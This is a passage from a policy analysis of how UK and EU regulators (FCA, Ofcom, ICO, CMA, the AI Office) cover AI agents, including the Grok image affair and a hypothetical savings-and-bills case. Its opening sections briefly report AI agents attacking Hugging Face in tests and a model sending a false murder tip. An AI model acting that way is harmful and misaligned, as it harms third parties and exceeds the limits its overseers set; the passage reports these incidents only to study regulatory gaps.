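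None of the incidents proves that an inaction gap exists, since none shows regulators with adequate powers leaving the matter to one another. California's emergency services office judged that it had no reportable incident, which is a question of what the reporting rules cover. OpenAI says it is working with dozens of government agencies around the world on unintended AI behaviour, according to the payments news site PYMNTS, so regulators were at least in contact with the company, though contact falls short of enforcement.

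The incidents therefore show a limited problem. Public bodies learned what had happened when the companies told them, and no law clearly required the companies to do so. The incidents don't establish that agents have already caused a serious harm that no regulator could deal with.

### What incident records leave out

Regulators in California are harder to judge because outsiders cannot look up whether a report of a critical AI safety incident led to any action, or which agency took it. Developers and members of the public can report these incidents in confidence through a portal run by Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. The statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, exempts the reports from California's public records law. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first weigh the risks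 to trade secrets and security.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A company may report more candidly if its competitors cannot read the report, and a detailed account of a break-in could help the next attacker. But secrecy also hides inaction. If an emergency services office sent a report to a consumer regulator and neither did anything more, the public would hear nothing, just as if the incident had never happened.

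Researchers collect incidents for a different purpose. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, a German AI news site. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst of them, chiefly to learn what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives. The answers could help prevent a repetition, but they would not show whether a regulator had the power to act, or used it. The number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of regulatory gaps, because even a hundred cases might include none that fell between regulators, and one case could be enough to show a serious defect in the law.

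### How far this applies to agents on sale

Most of these incidents happened under conditions that customers do not encounter, which is the strongest reason for caution about them. The hacking tests used models with safeguards removed or reduced. OpenAI's research model carried out most of the activity at Hugging Face, and Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had less supervision than assistants and operators, which the DRCF estimated in March made up most practical uses.

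The false murder tip is the least dramatic of the incidents but probably the most relevant to consumers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic sells, was doing ordinary tasks on web pages, not a hacking exercise. Its list of prohibitions covered most of the obvious dangers, but the model did something harmful that the list had missed. A customer who tells an agent to cut her bills is likely to give it far fewer instructions than Anthropic did, and she has no staff to search its logs.

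Reliable accounts of agents losing consumers' money are much scarcer than these reports from laboratories. Such losses may be rare, or people may be taking them to their bank or the shop as ordinary disputes, where the agent's involvement may go unrecorded. Products such as dots and ChatGPT Wallet are also very new, so disputes about what they bought or arranged have had little time to reach a regulator.

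## Where are the gaps in the United Kingdom?

The four regulators in the DRCF agree that existing UK regimes apply to AI agents. Some British law applies to almost any agent, but a person who has lost money needs a law that covers her loss and a body that can get the money back. In finance she may have neither, because the maker of a general-purpose AI tool can influence what people do with their savings without being authorised by the FCA. Online safety law had a similar gap in early 2026. When people used a chatbot to make illegal sexual images, Ofcom could investigate the social network that spread them, but not the creation of such images by the chatbot's standalone service.

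### One shop assistant, four regulators

The retailer's AI assistant in the DRCF's example can recommend products and arrange refunds. It reads customers' profiles and purchase histories, and it can place orders, apply discounts and issue vouchers within preset spending limits. It also deals with payment processors, credit reference agencies, insurers and couriers, and with other agents that adjust prices and supplies.

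For the ICO, much depends on what the agent decides alone. Data protection law has special provisions for solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and the DRCF suggests that offering credit or applying a loyalty discount could trigger them. The retailer would then need to give a person a real say in the decision, not just a token check. It would also have to tell customers how it uses their data.

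The FCA has an interest only if the agent deals with financial products such as store credit. The retailer might then need authorisation and might also owe customers the Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid foreseeable harm.

The CMA could act on several grounds. Besides obstructing refunds, the agent might break consumer law by relying on unfair contract terms or steering customers away from rivals' offers. Competition law would also apply if the agent passed commercially sensitive information to competitors or its pricing amounted to collusion. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide whether a firm has broken consumer law without going to court, and it can then impose fines and secure redress for consumers. For ordinary shopping, this makes it the most useful of the four regulators to customers who have lost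 money, although it picks cases that affect many people and does not settle individual complaints.

Ofcom's role depends on whether the agent lets users search more than one website or database, because the Online Safety Act 2023 regulates services that do. In the DRCF's first hypothetical, the agent does not offer general search or comparison across other retailers' sites. In a second version, it collects prices from other shops or finds alternatives when an item is out of stock. The agent could then count as a search service, in which case the retailer would have duties under the Act concerning illegal content, such as fraud, and content harmful to children.

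These duties fit a shopping agent poorly. They concern what users may encounter, but an agent can act on a fraudulent page that its user never sees. They also don't cover bad purchases. A customer whose agent searched ten sites and bought the wrong washing machine would have no grounds for complaint under the Act, even if the agent were a regulated search service.

The retailer is also an easy case because a single well-known British company runs the agent for its own customers. That company is clearly responsible, and all four regulators can act against it. The example shows which laws might apply, but not which regulator would take the case or whether a customer would get her money back.

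### Grok and the Online Safety Act

In January 2026, people were using Grok, a chatbot from the AI company xAI, to create demeaning sexual images of real people, including children. Grok had an account on the social network X, where the images spread, and was also available as a standalone service. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and a week later opened a formal investigation into whether X had done enough to assess and reduce the risk of such images spreading, and to take them down quickly (Ofcom, 2026).

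The standalone service was harder to deal with. According to Ofcom, the Online Safety Act does not regulate a chatbot at all if it meets three conditions:

- People can interact only with the chatbot, not with other users.
- The chatbot does not search multiple websites or databases when it responds.
- It cannot generate pornographic content.

The Act only partly covers a chatbot that fails one of these conditions. An image that a chatbot creates without searching the internet is generally covered only if it is pornographic or if users can share it with other users of the chatbot. If it is pornographic, the provider must use age checks to keep children out. Ofcom was therefore considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks, but said it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by the standalone service.

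The same image could thus be inside or outside Ofcom's remit depending on where someone made it. It was user-generated content, like any other post, if they made it on X, but not if they made it in a private conversation with the standalone chatbot, even though the person pictured might be just as distressed to learn of it.

Ofcom already knew about this limit. It had set out the same three conditions in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), published on 18 December, less than three weeks before it contacted X. It also noted that only government and Parliament could change its powers.

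As a cross-sector regulator, the ICO could investigate conduct that a regulator of particular services could not. On 3 February it opened an investigation into both X and xAI, covering the development of Grok as well as its use. According to Ofcom, the ICO would look into whether the companies had processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they had built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so the ICO did not need to establish that Grok was a search service or a social network. But the ICO's power depends on the use of somebody's data, so it would be much less help against illegal images of invented people.

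The criminal law changed during the affair. Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent, or threatening to, was already an offence, even if the image was AI-generated. From 6 February it also became an offence to create such an image or request its creation. The new offence applies to the person who makes the request, whichever service they use, but it did not give Ofcom any new power over the provider. In December 2025 the Secretary of State told a parliamentary committee that the government would look at how chatbots should be regulated. Ofcom's account describes the law as it stood on 3 February 2026. Any later extension of the illegal-content duties to private conversations with chatbots would remove the obstacle Ofcom met with xAI.

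The complaint about Grok concerned images that a chatbot made on request, not purchases or contracts that an agent made on a user's behalf. Many agents will not meet the condition about searching because they consult several websites to do their work, so Ofcom is likely to have some power over a larger share of agents than of simple chatbots. That power would still be over content, and an agent that signs its user up to a bad contract has not shown her anything illegal.

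A regulator may have power over where a harm spreads but not where it starts. Ofcom could question X about the images on its network, but it had no power over their creation elsewhere. Similarly, if an AI agent chooses a broadband contract, Ofcom can question the broadband company about it but not the agent's maker.

### Why general-purpose tools fall outside the FCA's perimeter

The FCA's perimeter depends on activities, not technology, so an AI company can come inside it by advising on investments, arranging deals or promoting financial products. Mills says the FCA can regulate these activities whether the firm is a bank, an insurer, a technology company "or even a dentist".

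EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots to be outside its remit, but that a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably be within it. In the FCA's view, the makers of general-purpose tools do not carry on regulated activities. Someone may ask such a tool about her pension in between questions about a recipe and a holiday, but the maker is selling her a subscription to a general assistant rather than investment advice.

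This distinction fits poorly with a test based on activity. Suppose a general-purpose tool prompts a man for his age, income and debts, then recommends that he move his savings into a particular fund. A human adviser who did the same for a fee would need authorisation. It is hard to see why the tool's advice should be treated differently just because the tool has other uses. Fatchett argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny".

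Mills does not go that far, but his review recommends that the FCA bring in legal experts to look at the same problem. They would examine three questions that appear unsettled: how the requirement that a firm act "by way of business" applies to general-purpose tools, where advice begins in a conversation, and how the rules on promotions and arranging deals apply when the conversation has no clear end.

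The remedy depends on which view is right. If Fatchett is right, at least some general-purpose tools are already giving regulated advice without authorisation, and the gap exists because the FCA has not acted against their makers, which it could do now. If the FCA is right, the rules don't cover these tools, and HM Treasury would have to extend the regulatory perimeter to close the gap.

The problem also begins before AI carries out any transactions. Mills rates how well each part of financial regulation copes as AI takes over more of the work. The perimeter works well while people use AI to look things up, but it comes under pressure once the AI recommends a product, even though the human still decides. At the most autonomous level, Mills warns, the perimeter "may no longer capture firms with influence over consumer outcomes". The Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable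 for parts of an authorised firm, copes for much longer, reaching what Mills calls a pressure point only when AI acts continuously and humans just monitor it. A bank's customer is therefore in a much stronger position than the user of a general-purpose tool, even if the bank's agent and the tool run on the same model.

The difference could widen if AI companies are paid to send users towards particular sellers. Mills expects them to develop referral arrangements, paid placement and preferential routing. A tool whose maker earned a fee for each saver it sent to an investment product would have much the same conflict of interest as an adviser on commission, possibly without the adviser's duties. Authorised firms told the review that they are already at a disadvantage, because the rules stop them from offering support as personal as a general-purpose tool can give. However, Mills had not seen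 technology firms trying to make financial services a core business, so in July 2026 this was still mainly a warning about where the market was heading.

### What users know about their protection

The best evidence on users' expectations is a survey for the Mills review. Yonder Consulting questioned 5,026 UK holders of everyday bank or savings accounts online between 21 and 29 April 2026. It asked them what would happen if they used a general-purpose AI service for financial advice and something went wrong. Only 40% correctly answered that there was no formal route for recourse.

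The other 60% includes both people who thought protections existed and people who did not know, because Mills groups them together. Someone who is unsure may be more careful than someone who is wrong. "No formal route" is also a simplification. The user of a general-purpose tool cannot take its maker to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' disputes with financial firms for free, but can still sue. Mills accepts that consumer law may sometimes provide redress, but notes that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, found in 2025 that the effectiveness of consumer law can depend on the context.

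The review's headline figure, that around 26% of people trust such tools for financial advice, is the share of survey respondents who agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice. Another 36% disagreed, and 67% were concerned about a lack of protection if something went wrong.

Fewer people are willing to let AI control their finances than to let it assist them. Among the 92% of respondents who reported at least one personal finance activity, such as budgeting or paying bills, 16% used AI to help. When Yonder described possible future services, 36% of respondents were willing to use one that only assisted them, 30% one that acted with their permission and 20% one that acted by itself within preset goals. Those answers date from April, five months before OpenAI launched dots, and people often behave differently once a product exists.

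A smaller FCA survey suggests that misunderstanding the regulation of AI financial information is common among young investors. EconoTimes reports that on 24 July the FCA surveyed 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering buying them. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, and 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. Both percentages are for subgroups of a small sample and do not represent the public as a whole.

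Neither survey shows what people would expect after an agent had acted for them. Yonder's question about recourse was about advice. Someone whose agent has moved her savings might reasonably think first of her bank, where she does have some protection.

### The FCA's response and its critics

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the regulator's main public response to the review in a speech at a Bloomberg event on 19 October. In *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, Rusu (2026) asked the makers of these tools to attach "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to any output about money, according to EconoTimes. The FCA set no deadline and had no obvious way to enforce the request, since it regards these tools as outside its remit.

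A good disclaimer could correct the mistake that 44% of those younger respondents made, but it would not give anyone access to the ombudsman. Disclaimers also suit chatbots better than agents, because a warning is of little use when the agent moves money months after the user read it.

EconoTimes also reports that the FCA was building six of the review's seven recommendations into its existing work. It planned to work with other regulators, industry and AI developers on a framework for identifying agents and establishing what authority they have. Rusu wanted reports of major incidents to cover serious AI failures and near misses. The FCA also published examples of good practice, such as testing results for different groups of customers, but these imposed no new requirements.

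It is unclear whether the FCA has begun the perimeter review that Mills recommended, or whether that review is among the six. Mills proposed it for within three to six months of his report, which came out on 6 July 2026, so that period ends on 6 January 2027.

The FCA may already have ruled out one of the review's possible outcomes. Mills wanted it to use the review's evidence to choose between amending its guidance, recommending that the government change the perimeter, and leaving things as they are. But on 22 October, Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reported that Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not call for new legislation on AI despite the risks. If that remains its policy, the FCA could still clarify what the perimeter covers, but it would not ask the Treasury to change it.

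The FCA's leaders had sounded more radical earlier in the year. In April, Rusu (2026) said in *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation* that agents that shop and pay would require "a fundamentally new approach". In June, the FCA's chief executive said in a speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026), that AI was evolving faster than traditional regulation. These statements are compatible with Woodroffe's, because a regulator can change how it supervises firms without a new law. But a new style of supervision would mainly affect the firms that the FCA already supervises.

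A report by the House of Commons Treasury Committee found that the FCA and the other main public financial institutions were not doing enough to manage the risks from AI in financial services, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA launches review about how AI will reshape retail financial services* (2026). The committee was criticising how the institutions were using their position, whereas Mills's concern about the perimeter is that some firms may be beyond the FCA's reach however hard it works. The committee could not compel a change, and Addleshaw Goddard's *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* describes parliamentary reports of this kind as applying pressure without creating binding rules.

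The FCA defends its rules on the grounds that they describe the results firms must achieve and so can cope with new technology. Mills largely agrees, and reports that respondents to his review did not want to replace the system. This is good evidence that the rules work for authorised firms, but weaker evidence about general-purpose tools. The same respondents raised the regulatory perimeter as a key issue.

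The regulators' joint claim about agents is also more conditional than it sounds. According to the detailed part of the DRCF's paper, the FCA's rules apply where firms build agents into regulated financial services, and Ofcom's apply where an agent falls within one of its regimes. Only the ICO and the CMA have economy-wide remits. If an agent's maker is neither a financial firm nor the provider of a service that Ofcom regulates, the claim mostly means that data protection, consumer and competition law still apply.

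### The savings-and-bills case in Britain

The subscriber who asked a general-purpose AI tool to cut her bills and improve the return on her savings would deal with four British regulators. In this version, she has lost £8,000 on an uninsured product and faces a £240 fee for leaving a broadband contract.

| Step | Body | Party it can reach | Power | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on her income and account details | ICO | The tool's maker and the comparison firm, according to their roles in handling the data | Order changes and impose fines | No compensation from the ICO, but she can sue |
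| Choosing the product that failed | FCA | The product's provider, if authorised; the tool's maker, if it carried on a regulated activity | Discipline authorised firms; take unauthorised ones to court | Ombudsman for complaints about authorised firms; possible court-ordered repayment by others |
| Paying £8,000 | FCA | Her bank and any firm that provided a payment service | Enforce payment rules | Refund if she did not authorise the payment; ombudsman if the bank refuses |
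| Signing the broadband contract | Ofcom | The broadband company | Enforce contract rules and impose fines | 14 days to cancel; afterwards, an independent dispute scheme |
| Sending 40 referral links | ICO | Whoever sent or instigated the marketing | Order changes and impose fines | Contacts can sue if they suffer damage |
| The service as a whole | CMA | Any of the businesses, if it broke consumer law | Investigate, decide and impose fines | Can secure redress, but does not take up individual complaints |

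The remedy for the subscriber's largest loss depends on how the law classifies the tool's choice of product. If choosing it amounted to advising on investments or arranging a deal, and the maker did so by way of business, it needed authorisation. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation is a criminal offence, and the FCA can ask a court to make the offender repay customers. She might also be able to get out of the agreement and recover her money from the other party, though a provider that has failed may have no money to return. If the tool's choice was not a regulated activity, or the product was not a type of investment that the Act covers, the FCA has no power over the choice.

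The payment is another way her case could fall within the FCA's remit. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, starting a payment from a customer's account at another institution can be a regulated service, known as payment initiation. If the tool reached her bank through an authorised payment firm, the FCA can hold that firm to account. If the maker started the payment itself, it may have provided a regulated service without permission. A company whose tool only discusses money can therefore move inside the FCA's perimeter once the tool starts making payments.

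The same regulations generally require a bank to refund a payment that its customer did not authorise. She authorises a payment by consenting to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the way she has agreed with her bank. It is doubtful whether "improve the return on my savings" counts as such consent. If she approved the transfer on her phone, the bank has a strong defence, even if she did not know what the product was. If the tool logged in with her password, the bank may argue that she was grossly negligent to share it. Mills points out that the payments rulebook assumes a human approver, and that the consent model for open banking, which lets other firms connect to a customer's account, requires a person to click "approve". The UK also has no standard way for people to authorise an agent to carry out a range of financial tasks, or for firms to verify the agent's identity.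 The ombudsman could decide her dispute with the bank, but would have few settled rules on agents to apply.

She could also sue the tool's maker. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business to provide services with reasonable care and skill. In England and Wales, a claim for £8,000 normally falls under the £10,000 small claims limit. But she would need to explain what a tool provided with reasonable care would have done differently, probably without seeing how this one reached its decision. A foreign company might ignore the judgment.

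The broadband contract is simpler. Ofcom's rules require the company to provide the main terms and a short summary before a customer is bound, and they limit a consumer's commitment to 24 months, the length of this contract. The company may have broken no rule if it showed the right documents to the software that clicked "accept". Ofcom's contract rules do not bind the maker of that software. The customer's best protection is the right to cancel most online contracts within 14 days, which she can use without a regulator's help. But she may not notice the contract in time, because the confirmation went to a mailbox that the tool reads for her.

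The Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 restrict unsolicited marketing by email and text, and they apply to anyone who "instigates" a message as well as to the sender. A company that rewards customers for sharing referral links could therefore be answerable for messages sent from their personal accounts. The ICO might take an interest if the same tool had sent links to the contacts of 50,000 subscribers, but the recipients would have to report the messages, and few people report messages from a friend.

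Only the CMA could readily treat what happened in the eleven minutes as one commercial service. Consumer law applies to the tool's maker whether or not the FCA has authorised it. The CMA could examine what the maker promised, whether its terms were fair and whether it told subscribers how the tool chose products. To justify a case, the CMA would want evidence that many people had suffered in the same way, but their complaints may be scattered among several other bodies.

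The link between the first two steps would be the hardest part to prove. If the comparison agent used her bank details to steer the tool towards the failed product, she could claim compensation in court for a loss caused by the misuse of her data. Once she knew the comparison firm was involved, she could use data protection law to help gather the evidence, by demanding a copy of the information the firm holds about her. The firm would normally have a month to reply.

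## Where are the gaps in the European Union?

Unlike the UK, the EU has a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce it against the makers of general-purpose models. But the Act is mainly a product safety law that governs how companies design, test and document AI. It does not give customers who lose money a right to get it back. Its strictest rules also apply only to a fixed list of uses, which does not include choosing investments for a saver. Data protection, financial and consumer law cover much of what remains, but often through authorities in different countries.

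### Who supervises an agent under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates models and systems separately. The model is the trained software underneath a product like ChatGPT, and the system is the product itself, with its interface and its connections to other software. An agent is usually a system built on a general-purpose model, so both sets of rules can apply to it. The Commission's AI Office is solely responsible for general-purpose models. Market surveillance authorities appointed by each member state supervise most systems. When a bank or other regulated financial firm uses a high-risk system in its financial services, the firm's financial supervisor normally supervises the system instead.

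In July 2026 the EU moved part of this work to Brussels. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the AI Office exclusive power over a system if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and its model. There are exceptions for critical infrastructure, the courts, regulated products and some systems that financial institutions provide. The AI Office also supervises any AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. For three typical agents, the result is as follows:

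- OpenAI's dots run on OpenAI's own models, so the AI Office supervises both.
- A start-up that builds a shopping agent on another company's model answers to national authorities for the agent, while the AI Office supervises the model.
- A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants normally answers to its financial supervisor for the scoring system.

Two agents that do the same job can therefore have different supervisors if one company trained its own model and the other bought access to someone else's. But the makers of the best-known assistants now answer to one authority under the Act instead of up to 27. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act covers American and other foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output.

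The AI Office can demand documents, order a company to give it access to a system or to keep its data, and inspect premises in the EU. It can also impose fines, with daily penalties for companies that do not cooperate. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask it to step in. The AI Office then has four months to say that it will act or explain why it will not. That rule should make gaps caused by inaction less likely, although the explanation goes to the national authority, not to the person harmed.

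The European Parliament and Council did less to help regulators share evidence. The AI Office may use the information it collects with these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. If it obtained an agent's logs, it could not simply hand them to a consumer authority for a case about misleading advertising. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents they need for their own work. A data protection authority probably qualifies, but a financial supervisor looking into unauthorised investment advice probably does not.

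### Which rules already apply

The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. On 2 August 2026 the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act and its new transparency rules, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Companies must now design their systems so that people know when they are dealing with an AI.

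The high-risk rules for listed uses such as credit scoring were also due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Both delays happened because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. Until the high-risk rules apply, the AI Office has broad powers over agents but few rules to enforce against them. An agent already on the market when the high-risk rules start will escape most of them until its design changes significantly. Developers update agents often, so this exemption may not last long.

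Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to developers that intend this result and to those that could reasonably foresee it but lack adequate safeguards. It covers private conversations with a chatbot, which Ofcom could not investigate in the case of Grok. The EU closed that gap by naming a specific harm, but it has not done the same for an agent that loses someone's savings.

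### Why a savings agent is probably not high-risk

If an agent counts as high-risk, its developer will have to manage its risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Those logs could be vital evidence for anyone whose agent goes wrong. But the category is narrow. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes the Act's list of high-risk uses as exhaustive. The uses fall into eight areas, such as employment and law enforcement, and only the Commission can add to the list, by a formal legal act.

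In personal finance, the list covers assessing creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. It includes a system that scores a person's credit before she can get a phone contract, but not an agent that chooses the contract for her. The draft also excludes buying stocks and securities from the "essential" services covered by the credit-scoring rule. Most of the listed uses involve an organisation judging or controlling a person, whereas the danger with a consumer's agent is that it will serve her badly.

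The Commission's draft treats an agent's linked actions as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a developer cannot avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a credit-scoring agent into harmless-looking parts. But touching several regulated fields does not make a task high-risk. If none of an agent's steps serves a listed high-risk purpose, the task as a whole is not high-risk either, however much damage the steps do together.

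Under the general principles in the same European Commission draft, a general-purpose AI tool can still count as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. An assistant that could rank job applicants might therefore be high-risk even for customers who only ask it about their bills.

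That would help those customers less than it seems. In its discussion of credit scoring, the draft limits the compliance check to the system's high-risk purpose. If the same principle applies to general-purpose tools, a maker would have to show that its tool properly ranks job applicants, but not that it properly handles savings. The maker could also leave the high-risk category by clearly ruling out the listed uses, without restricting what the tool does with money. The guidelines are not binding and the final version may differ, but they are the best indication of how the Commission reads the law.

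Some rules apply to every agent, and the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* highlights the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. These could cover an agent that pressured its user into a ruinous purchase. They fit less well when one company's agent misleads another's, because the bans concern practices that distort people's behaviour.

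### Can the authorities keep up?

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act suits agents poorly even when its strictest rules apply. The article, first published in March 2026 and later revised to cover the Omnibus, concentrates on high-risk agents built on the most powerful models. These agents are subject to the most rules, so the article's criticisms do not depend on choosing lightly regulated examples.

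Their first criticism concerns monitoring. Regulators receive most of their information before a product goes on sale, but an agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions it gets later. Developers must make human oversight possible, yet the Act does not clearly require the organisations that use an agent to carry it out. The gap is wider for consumers' agents, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal purposes. When a private person runs an agent, nobody may have a deployer's duties.

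Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate the division of enforcement work between the AI Office and national authorities and could delay a response. The developer of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Even a likely link can be hard to establish if the model, an outside tool and the user's settings all contributed. The Act also gives individuals no right to sue. As a partial substitute, the Act is on the list of EU laws that approved consumer organisations can enforce through collective actions, so they could sue a developer whose breach harmed many consumers.

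The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140, and only some of them work on enforcement. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earn the equivalent of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 for technical staff at METR.

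The Commission's guidance on agents resolves little of this. The Commission says that agents are not a separate category and that the Act's definitions of a system and a model are wide enough to cover them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky had warned that the definition of an AI system might miss agents' autonomous actions. But the Commission is probably right, because that definition already mentions autonomy and influence on "physical or virtual environments". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, conclude that agents meet every part of it.

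Gardhouse and colleagues also accept that most agents are AI systems, but argue that the rules work badly for them. The European Commission calls its own views on this "only preliminary". It does say that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether it counts as one of the most powerful models, whose makers have extra duties. It has also invited outside bidders to help evaluate the safety of agents, which suggests that it lacks some of the expertise it needs.

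The Commission's actions since August are a better reply than its guidance. A Commission regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, allows it to demand as much access to a general-purpose model as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Supervision therefore continues after a product goes on sale. So far, though, this activity has concerned powerful models and dramatic incidents rather than failures such as an agent buying its user a bad investment.

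The criticism about resources holds up best. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. That is slightly more than the 30 whom Gardhouse and colleagues count at METR, so their comparison looks less alarming than it did, but METR does not have to enforce a law. The Omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources" without giving a figure. It also lets the AI Office recover its costs from companies that break the rules, but this will help only after the office has won a case.

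### One task, several countries

Nannini and colleagues list the laws that apply to nine categories of agent and find that an agent's legal duties depend on what it does and whom it affects, not on how it works internally. For example, an agent that handles invoices must comply with data protection law. If it also gives investment advice, it comes under the EU's investment rules, and if it judges whether people are creditworthy, it is high-risk under the AI Act.

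These laws fill much of the space that the AI Act leaves, but they have different rules about which country's authority acts.

| Area of law | Part of an agent's task | Authority that normally acts |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Collecting and sharing personal data | The one where the company has its main EU base, or each country's own if it has none |
| Payments and investments | Starting payments, advising on investments, arranging deals | The one that authorised the firm, usually in its home country |
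| Online platforms | Meeting illegal content or manipulative design on a platform | The one where the platform has its EU base, with the Commission in charge of the largest |
| Consumer law | Relying on misleading claims or accepting unfair terms | The one in the consumer's country, with help from others in cross-border cases |
| Telecoms | Signing a phone or broadband contract | The one in the country where the customer gets the service |
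| Electronic marketing | Sending unsolicited messages | Usually the one in the recipients' country |

Making the company's home authority responsible spares a firm that serves the whole EU from 27 investigations into the same conduct, and lets one authority get to know it well. But the authority that victims complain to may not be able to act. If someone complains to the authority in her own country about a misuse of her data, and the company has its EU base elsewhere, that authority usually has to pass the case on and wait for a draft decision.

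The EU has procedures for settling disagreements between authorities that enforce the same law, such as a binding vote by the European Data Protection Board. It has fewer such procedures when an agent's task involves several laws. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a competition authority may consider whether a company broke data protection law, but must consult the data protection authorities.

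The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and forbids them from using designs that manipulate users. But it does not cover an agent's poor choice of a lawful product, and many agents are not online platforms.

### What a harmed user can claim

The EU planned two laws on compensation for harm from AI but adopted only one. In 2022 the Commission proposed the other, an AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue over harm that AI has caused through someone's fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the company's fault caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

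The withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have given only limited help to someone who lost money through a savings agent. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence only for high-risk systems. For other systems, such as a savings agent, they could have presumed causation only if the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove. National law would still have decided whether the claimant could claim for a purely financial loss.

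The surviving law is the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A harmed person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. If the developer is outside the EU, the claimant can usually sue its importer or authorised representative instead.

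The directive covers three kinds of damage to private individuals:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for work.

The directive does not cover purely financial loss or a breach of privacy on its own. A person could claim if her agent deleted her family photographs, or if it turned off the heating in winter and caused a pipe to burst, but not if it put her savings into a product that failed. Financial losses such as lost earnings count only if they follow from damage that the directive covers, such as an injury.

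OpenAI brought dots to the European Economic Area on 2 December 2026, a week before the new rules' starting date, so the version it launched may fall under the old 1985 directive, which does not clearly apply to software. A later update that substantially changes the product could bring it under the new rules.

### The savings-and-bills case in the Netherlands

Suppose the subscriber lives in the Netherlands. An American company built her general-purpose AI tool on its own model and has its main EU base in Ireland. The comparison firm is Spanish, and the uninsured product came from a Lithuanian company. She has lost €8,000 and faces a €240 fee for leaving her broadband contract.

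She would deal mainly with four Dutch authorities. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) enforces data protection law, and the Autoriteit Financiële Markten (AFM) polices how financial firms treat their customers. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the central bank, supervises the soundness of banks and payment firms. The Autoriteit Consument en Markt (ACM) is responsible for competition, consumer law and telecoms.

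| Step | Body | Party it can reach | Power | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on her income and account details | Irish and Spanish data protection authorities, with the AP taking her complaint | The tool's maker (Ireland) and the comparison firm (Spain) | Order changes and impose fines | No compensation from the authorities, but she can sue |
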